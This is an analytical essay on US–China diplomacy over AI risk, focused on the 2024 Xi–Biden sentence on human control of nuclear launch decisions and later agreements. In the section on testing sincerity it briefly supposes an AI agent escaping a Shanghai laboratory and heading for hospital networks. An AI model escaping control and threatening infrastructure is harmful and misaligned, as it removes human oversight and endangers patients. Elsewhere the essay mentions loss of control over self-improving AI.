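A commitment binds a government only if some conduct would break it. By that standard, the American and Chinese summaries of the Xi–Biden meeting in November 2023 contain almost nothing binding. The American summary at least mentions risk, but sets no standard or deadline. The Chinese one promises only talks, so China could keep that promise by attending a meeting.

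Brookings, which compared the two governments' accounts, points out that "AI" has no specific meaning in many US–China discussions. It can refer to self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, face-swapping apps, ChatGPT or the end of humanity. Appeals to responsibility are just as vague. Xi's September remark about developing AI well and controlling it well could refer to labels on fake videos or to systems that design their own successors, which would require very different agreements.

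Kevin Allison, a colleague of Lewis's, thinks the problem goes beyond loose wording because the two governments define "risk" differently, and Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Communist Party. If so, both could promise to reduce AI risks while the Americans meant biological weapons and Chinese officials meant political content.

That described Chinese policy better a few years ago than it does now. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites Concordia AI's finding that as AI agents have spread, Chinese concern has shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do. The number of frontier AI safety papers published in China each month grew by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Emily Otto, another of Lewis's colleagues, agrees that the two countries define safety differently but expects both to worry about losing control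 of self-improving AI.

Broad duties can become specific later, and there are many proposals for how. Before the two governments had held any talks on AI, Brookings suggested a common understanding that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons, and Xi and Biden affirmed something very close to that in November 2024. Singer would start with how to test models for extreme risks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggests exchanges on reporting safety incidents, detecting deepfakes and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Vagueness is thus a fair criticism of what leaders and spokespeople have said about responsibility, but not of what scholars have proposed. MacCarthy and Schonander favour a modest exchange of technical practices over binding terms or anything like arms control.

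### An American duty to stay ahead

Some Americans think their country's strength gives it a responsibility to keep its lead over China, rather than to share leadership. McGuire says the "only responsible path" is "maximum pressure", which means tightening export controls to widen the gap.

Before the May summit, McGuire put China eight months behind the United States and expected it to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Chinese companies made up some of the difference by smuggling chips, renting them through the cloud and buying those the rules still allowed. McGuire estimates that closing these loopholes could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then, McGuire argues, want limits on American AI badly enough to accept limits on its own, and it would keep to them for fear that superior American models would detect any cheating.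 The alternatives McGuire sees are to let China catch up and hope for good faith, or to wait for a disaster to change Beijing's mind, as the Cuban missile crisis changed minds in Washington and Moscow.

Anthropic gave a different reason for staying ahead in a policy memo that Domino Theory describes. The company argued that if Chinese models caught up, developers in both countries would rush their releases and both governments would hesitate to regulate. Bessent doubted in May that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were ahead. In July he called China overtaking the United States in AI the "biggest risk", greater than safety or job losses, according to *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026) in Science and Technology Daily, an official Chinese newspaper. The article's title mocks Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who had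 cast the United States as the "superhero" of global AI and China as the "supervillain".

Distrust underlies all these objections, and it does not follow party lines. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that talks would probably involve intellectual property theft and that China might not be a trustworthy partner. Andy Kim, also a Democrat, was open to a dialogue, and the Republican James Lankford supported one.

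A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to improve safety. Thorbecke notes that American developers seem to face the strongest pressure from one another, and a two-year lead over China would not make OpenAI wait for Google. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, says that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder. Mallaby observes that export controls did not stop China from building powerful AI.

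McGuire's argument also has a difficulty. Leading Chinese military strategists, McGuire reports, regard arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Such strategists would see an American offer made when China was two years behind as proof that they were right. The Cold War evidence is mixed. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union when the two signed their first agreements in 1963, but they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when Moscow had largely caught up.

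McGuire nevertheless supports a dialogue limited to safety. McGuire and Singer disagree about how much it could achieve while China is still close behind.

### The "China responsibility theory"

The "China responsibility theory" (中国责任论, *Zhongguo zeren lun*), debated in China, is the claim that the country should do more for the world as it becomes stronger. Nordin and Smith explain that some Chinese scholars support it and want China to rethink its national interest accordingly. Others see it as a trap. Mao sorts the participants in this debate by how nationalist or internationalist they are and how far they want China to fulfil international responsibilities.

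The suspicious version was common after the global financial crisis. Beijing Review's *Reflect on 'China's Responsibility' Theories* (2010), a commentary from Xinhua, complains that Western countries had assigned China separate responsibilities for its trade surplus, savings, exchange rate, lending, energy use and carbon emissions. It accuses those countries of exaggerating China's strength so that China would take on costs that slowed its development. Huo Jianguo, who headed a research academy under the Commerce Ministry, called this "puffing it to death", meaning that foreigners were flattering China into burdens it could not carry. The commentary returns to the older view that China's first duty was to its own people, which Nordin and Smith call "self-responsibility".

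Jin Canrong of Renmin University rejected the idea of a conspiracy. In an interview with Zhang Zhouxiang for *Onus not binding on China* (2011), Jin said that the older "China threat theory" assumed China was evil, whereas the responsibility theory assumed only that it was powerful. Jin saw this as a sign that the West was coming to accept China's rise, the recognition Lewis thinks Xi still wants. But Jin objected to the West choosing China's duties. Washington wanted a more open Chinese market, a smaller trade surplus, more liberal politics, more military transparency and help curbing the North Korean and Iranian nuclear programmes. Jin thought these demands came close to asking China to rebuild itself on the American model.

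The suspicion had some basis. Kopra (2016) argues in *Great Power Management and China's Responsibility in International Climate Politics* that American talk of "responsible great powerhood" was an attempt to redirect and constrain China's position in the world. Even so, China did emit more greenhouse gas than any other country, so the American demand could be justified even if it also served American interests.

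### Chinese suspicion of AI safety talks

No Chinese author appears to have applied the term 中国责任论 to AI. One likely reason is that China now claims this responsibility itself, so its writers can hardly accuse foreigners of inventing it or exaggerating China's strength. Jin's objection about who chooses the duties is still relevant, though.

The clearest example comes from Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV that often signals official thinking. On 30 August 2026, its writers said American proposals for "control" were an attempt to make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies", according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Before any substantive talks, they wanted Washington to prove that American AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits.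 They also wanted the two sides to decide together which matters were real security threats and which were ordinary competition. Xi had made the point more mildly in July, when he said AI must always remain under human control and, as Thorbecke reports, also opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

Cai holds this view and still accepts the duty. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai calls building guardrails one of the "global responsibilities shared by China and the United States", but Cai has also written that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks the United States had defined alone. The two statements are consistent, since countries that share a duty have good reason to write the rules together. Chen Xia is more cynical and says Washington is using the talks to lock other nations into permanent disadvantage, seeking "maximum political gain at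 minimum cost". Lewis accuses Xi of almost the same thing.

Calls to slow AI down arouse particular suspicion. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the United States to coordinate a slowdown with China. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering". According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), the proposal looked in China like an attempt to preserve the American lead. That suspicion has some basis, because the leading country would keep its lead if both slowed down by the same amount. In 2010 Chinese critics feared that responsibility would cost China money and slow its growth, and now they fear that it would keep China permanently behind the United States.

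Which country a limit would bind first depends on the kind of limit. One that applies once models reach a certain capability would bind American companies first, because they would get there first, and Chinese companies could continue to catch up in the meantime. Otto wants the United States to go first in any case, by forbidding its laboratories to fully automate their research and development. Xiao replies more modestly that dialogue can help prevent a crisis even though it cannot end the competition. On that view, China can take part without trusting American motives.

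### How to tell sincere use from strategic use

Statements alone can't settle which sceptics are right, because a government that cared only about advantage would make the same statements. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be sincere or merely strategic. If both kinds of government would make a speech about responsibility, hearing it doesn't change the observer's estimate. Now suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of sincere governments would accept a burdensome rule, but only 10% of strategic ones would. If the government accepts the rule, the probability that it is sincere rises from 50% to about 86%. If it refuses, the probability falls to about 31%. A commitment is therefore informative only if an insincere government would probably avoid it.

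Beijing could, for example, require every leading Chinese developer to publish its safety test results. This would show much more commitment than a promise to do what China already planned, because it would burden companies that the government wants to succeed. Only five of the ten leading developers reported any such results with a release in the past year, according to the Concordia AI figures that Thorbecke cites.

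It also matters whether officials say the same thing at home as abroad. If Beijing told foreigners that it owed the world restraint but told its own companies only to win, foreigners would be right to discount the first message. Xue Lan's interview with People's Daily, translated by Pekingnology, is mildly reassuring because it told Chinese readers that their country's technical progress brings responsibilities. But that message also flatters its readers. Orders to regulators and companies would be better evidence, because the recipients would have to give something up to follow them.

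The hardest test of a government's sincerity is whether it accepts a duty without getting a concession in return. Suppose Chinese officials learned that an AI agent had escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai and was heading for American hospital networks. Warning Washington at once, with every chip control still in place, would be strong evidence that they were sincere, while bargaining over the warning would be strong evidence that they were not.

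Asking the other side to accept the same rule is different from asking for a concession in return. Yuyuantantian's demand for equal audits is reasonable if the aim is a joint limit, but it does not justify delaying precautions that China could take alone.

Americans who say their country has a duty to stay ahead should face the same tests. The most revealing test would be whether Washington would hold back a dangerous American model even if that let China catch up. If it never would, its claims of responsibility would be hard to distinguish from a wish to win.

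## What Xi and Biden said about nuclear weapons and AI in November 2024

On 16 November 2024, Xi and Biden agreed on a single sentence about AI and nuclear weapons. They were in Lima, Peru, for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and it was their last meeting before Biden left office. The sentence was the most specific agreement on AI that a Chinese and an American president had reached by the end of 2024. Supporters of US–China talks cite it as proof that the two governments can manage AI risks together. How strong that proof is depends on the sentence's wording and on how the two sides arrived at it.

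### The American text

The White House readout has one paragraph on AI. In it, Xi and Biden made a general promise to address AI's risks, improve its safety and promote AI for the good of all. They also "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In a separate sentence on military AI, they stressed the need to "consider carefully the potential risks" and to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner".

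The companion sentence covers drones, targeting software and every other military use of AI, but it constrains little, because a general could call almost any programme prudent. By contrast, a computer that launched nuclear missiles on its own would plainly breach the nuclear statement.

The nuclear statement does not mention AI, so readers must infer the connection from the surrounding paragraph. Taken literally, it would also rule out a simple automatic trigger that uses no AI. Xinhua's two-paragraph news item *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the connection explicit, reporting that the leaders wanted human control "instead of AI".

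### The Chinese texts

Xi and Biden did not sign a joint document, so the Chinese wording matters as much as the American. Beijing published two different accounts on 17 November. The main one, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), appeared at 08:28. In its English version, the nuclear statement matches the White House's almost word for word, except that the presidents "stressed" rather than "affirmed" the need for human control. But it omits the sentence on military AI that accompanies the nuclear statement in the White House account. On AI in general, it mentions cooperation and "AI for good for all", but not risk or safety.

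In the Chinese-language text, which Han and Yang filed from Lima for Xinhua, the nuclear point is the last clause of a sentence otherwise about AI governance. The clause, 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, means roughly "the decision to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control". Its place in that sentence makes the connection to AI clearer in Chinese than in English.

The point comes near the end of the account in both languages, after long passages on Taiwan, trade and the South China Sea. The account gives each president's views first and the points of agreement last, so an item on AI would have come late in any case. The placement might still reflect Chinese reluctance, as the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggested.

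The missing companion sentence is weaker evidence of reluctance than it seems, because a second Chinese account includes it. About three and a half hours after the first account, the Chinese Foreign Ministry posted a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). It lists the nuclear statement, the companion sentence and a commitment to deal with AI's risks among the meeting's "common understandings". China therefore accepted the whole American paragraph in public, but left part of it out of its main account. China had been similarly reticent in its readout after Woodside in 2023.

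Xi also spoke about responsibility in Lima, where the last of his seven lessons from the previous four years was that both countries should "shoulder the responsibilities of major countries" and keep humanity's future in mind. He did not mention nuclear weapons or AI under that lesson, and brought up AI under a different one, as one of several global challenges that called for cooperation. So the responsibility argument was no more explicit in Lima than it had been at Woodside.

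### How the two sides reached agreement

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the United States and China had never made this statement before, according to the White House transcript. The principle was not new to Washington. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, the US government had promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to the president's nuclear decisions, and had made a similar commitment with Britain and France. An American national security memorandum of October 2024 also dealt with the subject, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. China's position did change in Lima, where it made its first statement of this kind, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

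By November 2024, American officials had wanted a pledge on human control of nuclear weapons for well over a year. In 2023 Sullivan publicly suggested requiring a human in the loop for the "command, control and deployment" of nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. News reports before the Woodside meeting that November predicted a pledge, and Breaking Defense wrote that the Chinese showed signs of being receptive. The meeting produced no pledge, and Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep talking with Foreign Minister Wang Yi.

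Lawfare suggested at the time that China had doubts partly because Washington had already bound itself and so was offering nothing new in return. It also pointed to reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal when an adversary makes it. Other states had doubts too. The United States included human control of nuclear weapons in a February 2023 draft declaration on military AI, but American diplomats had removed the clause by November of that year so that it would not become a "stumbling block" for governments that might otherwise sign.

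The Geneva talks on AI in May 2024 probably contributed little. A Reuters report, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024), says they are not believed to have covered nuclear decisions. It also describes months of American pressure on China, which had long resisted nuclear arms talks. According to The Washington Times (2024), Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell said in June that China was reluctant to discuss anything that might limit its growing arsenal but might be willing to talk about AI in nuclear command. Sullivan and Wang met again outside Beijing on 27 and 28 August, according to The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024). Their channel is the most likely place for the two sides to have agreed on the sentence on human control.

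Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the negotiation took more than a year. He writes that agreement was uncertain because Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with Washington would publicly separate Beijing from Moscow. In an interview for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Sullivan said that the Chinese naturally see American proposals for limits as "a trap". Sullivan believed that Xi and Wang were convinced of the need for some cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

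This account comes from an American official who worked to secure the agreement and has some reason to present it as hard won. Chinese officials have said far less. When a reporter in Lima asked whether Beijing had changed its position, Sullivan declined to speak for Beijing and said only that the two sides now had an agreement they had lacked at Woodside.

### China at the Seoul summit

The reporter was thinking of the second international summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which South Korea hosted in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore as co-hosts. According to the South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), 61 states supported the summit's non-binding "Blueprint for Action". The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul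 Summit on Use of AI* reports that about 30 of the 96 countries that attended, including China, did not endorse it. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

The Blueprint, published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), covers military AI in general, from intelligence to logistics. One clause calls for human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The United States, Britain and France had used the same words in their own commitment, and American diplomats had cut this wording from their declaration in 2023.

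Beijing gave no reason for staying out. According to Fox News (2024), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told reporters the next day that China had sent a delegation and explained its principles, and she referred them to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Fox that China is wary of any agreement it has not helped to design. That may partly explain the decision, but China had endorsed a "call to action" at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in 2023. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* describes the earlier text as modest.

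China may not have changed its mind when Xi accepted human control in Lima, although it looks like a reversal. The Blueprint's clause extends to the steps that inform a nuclear decision and carry it out, whereas the Lima sentence covers only the decision. The Blueprint also contained many other provisions, any of which Beijing might have disliked. And in Lima, China was negotiating with one other government, rather than deciding whether to join a text that South Korea and its co-hosts had prepared.

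China's delegate in Seoul, Ma Shengkun of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said all countries, "especially the major powers", should take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). His statement applies the responsibility argument to weapons, with heavier duties for the strongest states. The same phrase later appeared in the Chinese spokesperson's version of the Lima sentence on military AI. The Americans may have supplied the sentence on nuclear weapons and the Chinese the one on military AI, but that is a guess from the wording alone.

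### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, five years of Track II dialogue between Brookings and CISS, the Tsinghua centre, laid the groundwork for what Xi and Biden agreed. The article offers no evidence for this.

Participants described the dialogue at a January 2025 Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*. Colin Kahl, who led the American team and had been a senior Pentagon official under Biden, said the two sides had held 11 rounds since October 2019. In the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, one of the dialogue's founders, thought these memos were especially useful because a country that believes its rival is ignoring the dangers has a reason to cut corners too.

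Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios for the group, including some about AI and nuclear weapons. She made sure nobody could tell whether the country in a scenario was China or the United States, so that participants would discuss the accident instead of defending their own side. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams. Lu Chuanying, one of the Chinese experts, recalled that almost everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop.

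Kahl said that the two teams had found they both wanted humans to control nuclear launch decisions, and that Xi and Biden had "endorsed this principle" in Lima. This is weaker than the claim about groundwork, since the presidents could have endorsed the principle without hearing of the dialogue. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation pays for the meetings, went further and traced the progress on nuclear decisions to the glossary of AI terms that the teams published in August 2024.

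The dialogue reported to both governments, but Washington had already adopted a broader version of the principle in 2022, so the claim depends on whether the dialogue changed minds in Beijing. The webinar speakers did not identify any Chinese official or document that it had influenced. In the article on the negotiation, Sullivan calls Track II talks valuable but does not credit them with the Lima sentence. The Tsinghua centre had also taken Chinese experts to the Seoul summit (CISS, 2024), but Beijing still declined to endorse the Blueprint. At most, the evidence suggests that the dialogue made the idea familiar to scholars whom Chinese officials consult.

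### What the sentence covers and omits

The decision to use nuclear weapons is one step in a longer process. Satellites and radars watch for incoming missiles, and officers judge whether the signals are real. Staff then prepare options and targets for the leader. If the leader orders an attack, others transmit the order and crews launch the weapons. AI could do part of the work at every stage, but the 2024 nuclear statement mentions only the decision.

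| Stage | What AI might do | 2024 nuclear statement | Seoul Blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Judge whether a radar signal is an attack | Silent | Human control, where critical to the decision |
| Decision support | Predict the enemy's next move and recommend a response | Silent | Human control, where critical to the decision |
| Targeting | Select targets and match weapons to them | Silent | Human control, where critical to the decision or its execution |
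| Decision to use | Order the attack | Human control | Human control |
| Execution | Transmit the order and launch the weapons | Silent | Human control, where critical to execution |

The omissions matter because a machine's mistake can lead a person to make a terrible decision. In September 1983, Soviet sensors picked up sunlight reflected from clouds and indicated that five American missiles were perhaps 20 minutes from detonating. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reasoned that a real American attack would be much larger, and did not recommend retaliation. Brookings tells the story to show why humans should make nuclear decisions. But Petrov's job was to interpret the warning, and others would have decided whether to fire. A government could replace an officer like Petrov with software and still honour what Xi and Biden affirmed, as long as a human leader gave the final order.

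The same Brookings article argues that a ban on AI starting a nuclear war should also cover conventional attacks on nuclear forces. Most of President Kennedy's advisers recommended such attacks during the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviets could have responded with nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence does not cover conventional attacks either.

Neither government defined "human control". A president who questioned advisers for an hour would clearly have it. One who had two minutes to approve a recommendation that nobody could check would have much less, but would still meet the wording. Automatic retaliation is a harder case because a leader could decide in advance to switch on a system that fires if it detects a nuclear explosion, but no person would then choose the moment of launch. Experts have not settled such questions. According to Dong Ting of CISS, the Brookings–Tsinghua group looked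 for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and also explored why the two sides understood the term differently.

The word "maintain", 维持 in the Chinese text, implies that both countries already had human control, so neither had to change anything. Sullivan agreed in Lima that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He saw a long-term danger in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. Such an easy promise is weak evidence of sincerity, although if Sullivan is right about Russia, making it publicly with the United States did hurt China diplomatically.

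The statement has no legal force. It consists of a sentence in each government's summary of a conversation, with no signatures, deadlines or procedure for complaints. Neither side can check whether the other is complying. Sullivan has since pointed out that algorithms are much harder to count than missiles, and an inspector would also need access to some of either country's most secret systems. A new president could ignore the sentence. When asked whether Trump would implement it, Sullivan said the incoming administration had given no assurances.

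The statement also does not limit the weapons themselves. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030. Sullivan distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it puts them, from nuclear risk reduction, which aims to prevent mistakes and miscalculation, and placed the Lima agreement under risk reduction. Sullivan said that responsible nuclear powers "have an obligation to work towards further steps", though whether China did so would be up to Beijing. This American appeal to special duties is based on having nuclear weapons rather than on leading in AI.

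Journalists have often described the agreement as broader than it was. For example, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports that the two sides agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would include the communications that carry a launch order. Trump and Xi did reach a broader understanding in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

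## Whether the nuclear statement is a precedent for wider agreement on AI

People who call the 2024 nuclear statement a precedent can be making different claims, each of which needs its own evidence. Some mean only that it shows Beijing and Washington can agree about AI. Others mean that later governments have to honour it, or that the human control Xi and Biden required for the decision to use nuclear weapons should also cover other uses of AI.

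### How Chinese writers use the statement

Nine public Chinese texts from 2025 and 2026 give a rough picture. All discuss China, the United States and AI at some length. The nine exclude brief official answers and second-hand summaries, because an omission in those would mean little. Five are essays in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a June collection from CISS, the Tsinghua centre. One of these had already appeared separately in May as Sun (2026), *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. The nine also include an essay on major-power responsibility by Fu Ying, the centre's founder, and a September 2026 article for *Foreign Policy* by Xiao Qian, its deputy director.

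The remaining two are Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants, and *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, a report by 陈 (2026) for the state broadcaster's programme *World Weekly*. Seven of the texts come from one centre and its leaders, so the sample reflects the views of a well-connected group of scholars more than Chinese opinion as a whole.

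Four of the nine cite the statement and five do not.

| Text | Subject | Use of the 2024 nuclear statement |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, May 2026 | US–China cooperation on AI | A red line for military AI and a foundation for further agreement |
| Fudan University, May 2026 | The Beijing summit | A sign that AI talks could reach wider strategic matters |
| Qi Haotian, June 2026 | Military AI | A political foundation for reducing risks |
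| 陈, October 2026 | The Washington summit | A step in the history of the talks |
| Fu Ying, 2025 or later | The responsibility of major powers | None |
| Xiao Qian, June 2026 collection | AI safety cooperation | None |
| Lu Chuanying, June 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | None |
| Dong Ting, June 2026 | AI-made disinformation | None |
| Xiao Qian, September 2026 | The renewed official dialogue | None |

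Sun gives the nuclear statement the most weight. Sun thinks Xi and Biden drew "a clear red line" for military AI and laid a foundation for managing its risks. Sun proposes that the two countries take the principle to the United Nations, encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and extend it to "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential". Track II talks could begin to identify those systems. Sun also thinks Trump's wish to look like a peace president gives the two sides an opening.

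Qi, who teaches at Peking University, calls the statement "an important political foundation" for cooperation on military risks, though the essay misdates it to December 2024. The Fudan researchers call it a milestone and say observers took it as a signal that the AI dialogue could extend into "broader strategic domains". They then report that the second round of talks never reached the agenda. The *World Weekly* report by 陈 lists the statement, along with the companion sentence on prudence in military AI, between the Geneva talks and the summits of 2026, but bases no argument on it.

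None of the nine cites the statement as evidence that China is a responsible major country. Fu's essay does not appear to mention it, which is surprising because the essay ends with a list of China's responsible actions on AI. A promise made jointly with an American president would have strengthened that list. Fu may have left it out because Washington had made the promise first, or because Beijing prefers to keep its nuclear arsenal out of discussions about AI, but both explanations are guesses.

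Lu and Dong were writing about other subjects, so little can be inferred from their not mentioning the statement. Xiao's omission is more significant. Her essay in the CISS collection recommends confidence-building measures for military AI and says that "some foundations already exist", but the foundations she names are Track II dialogues. Her September article refers back to the Geneva talks but doesn't mention Lima. Chinese scholars can use the statement as a precedent when it suits their argument, but it is not a standard reference even among specialists.

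### Evidence that the two governments can agree

The modest claim has support outside China. On the eve of the May 2026 summit, *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, said that the statement had eased worries about automated launch decisions and, perhaps more importantly, had "demonstrated that agreement was possible among major powers on this topic". *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls the statement a "valuable first step". ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with former American officials, treats it as "only the starting point".

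The statement proves that the two governments could agree on that topic. It is weak evidence that they could agree on anything harder, and little in the next eighteen months suggested that they could. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025, both sides said they would pursue mutually beneficial cooperation on AI. Sun takes this as a sign that both Democratic and Republican administrations see a need to engage China on AI. But no official talks on AI risk followed until 2026.

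When Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks in May 2026, the subject had changed. Bessent wanted a protocol that would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". The Fudan researchers point out that this moved the discussion away from direct military competition and towards a threat that both countries could accept as shared. The officials had changed too. Sullivan and Wang Yi, who handled security and foreign policy, had probably prepared the Lima sentence, whereas trade and economic officials did much of the work on AI before the Beijing summit. If Lima had started a process, some of the same topics or officials would probably have reappeared.

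The agreements of autumn 2026 are better evidence that the two governments can agree about AI. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports, and in November they reached an understanding about military decisions. Lima shows that an agreement was also possible under a president of the other party, so the later ones do not depend entirely on Trump.

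### Its standing since January 2025

The statement has no legal force, so it lasts only as long as each government chooses to keep to it. The Trump administration has reaffirmed the principle, though not the agreement with China. In its national report for the May 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), it promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers: China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, an American fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, lists what each has promised.

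The American promise of 2026 closely follows the Biden administration's promise of October 2022, so it covers more than the Lima sentence. Congress also endorsed a version of the principle in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which calls for "positive human actions" when anyone executes a president's nuclear decision. Washington could keep all these commitments even if China withdrew from the Lima statement. Chatham House had urged Trump and Xi to reaffirm the statement together in Beijing, but the Arms Control Association's list of American commitments, updated two months later, includes no joint reaffirmation.

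China also restated the principle in its own words in a November 2025 white paper on arms control. The paper says that human beings must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. This goes beyond nuclear weapons, but Beijing can decide which systems count as "relevant".

#### The other nuclear powers

All five recognised nuclear powers have now made some promise of this kind. Britain and France made theirs with the United States in 2022, earlier than the Lima sentence and in broader terms, so Sun's proposal to win them over comes late.

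Sullivan says Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia said that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in nuclear matters. But in comments on a UN resolution, it objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, on the grounds that international law does not define them. Among states outside the NPT, India has said that nuclear decisions will remain under human control, and Pakistan wants every nuclear-armed state to endorse the principle.

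These promises overlap, but they are not an agreement. The Arms Control Association finds no shared definitions or limits on how states may use AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussions between the major nuclear powers about how to apply the principle. In November 2026 China, Russia and the United States agreed to hold talks on preventing nuclear proliferation, according to AP's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (2026). Those talks might one day cover AI, but the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries is a different problem from the use of AI in nuclear operations.

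#### Votes and summits

The United States voted against a UN text that closely resembled its own policy. On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved two resolutions on military AI, a general one by 166 votes to 5 and one on nuclear command by 115 to 8, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States and Russia opposed both.

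The full Assembly adopted the nuclear resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It calls for "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The United Nations lists Britain, France, Russia and the United States among the nine opponents. China did not vote against the resolution, but it may have abstained rather than voted in favour.

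Three of the four Western governments had already promised human control over much of the same process, so the Western votes need not mean that these governments want machines in charge. The opening of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) was a likely obstacle, because it reaffirms that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use. The governments may also have disliked letting states without nuclear weapons set conditions on how nuclear-armed states command theirs.

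Similarly, China declined to endorse the Seoul Blueprint but accepted human control in Lima two months later. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the declarations of the REAIM summits on military AI as "shunned by China and India", though China did endorse the modest first one in 2023. In November 2026, opposition from the United States and Russia weakened a UN agreement on autonomous weapons, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States and China both seem more willing to promise human control in their own words, or to each other, than to accept a text written by many states. This makes Sun's idea of taking the Lima principle to the United Nations together less likely to succeed.

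### From nuclear decisions to AI in general

Between 2024 and 2026, official statements applied human control to more and more things.

| Date | Occasion | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Xi and Biden in Lima | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2025 | China's arms control white paper | "All relevant weapons systems" |
| July 2026 | Xi at an AI conference in Shanghai | AI in general, "always" |
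| September 2026 | Xi at the White House | The development of AI |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Military decisions, in which people must be "involved" |

China's existing position on military AI is another likely source of Xi's 2026 statement that AI must always be under human control, so the statement does not show that the Lima principle had spread from one case to all the others. Qi writes that Beijing has "repeatedly argued" that states, and especially major powers, should keep military AI safe, controllable and under human control. Qi cites a position paper and the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published a year before Lima. Xi could have made his 2026 statement even if he had never discussed the subject with Biden.

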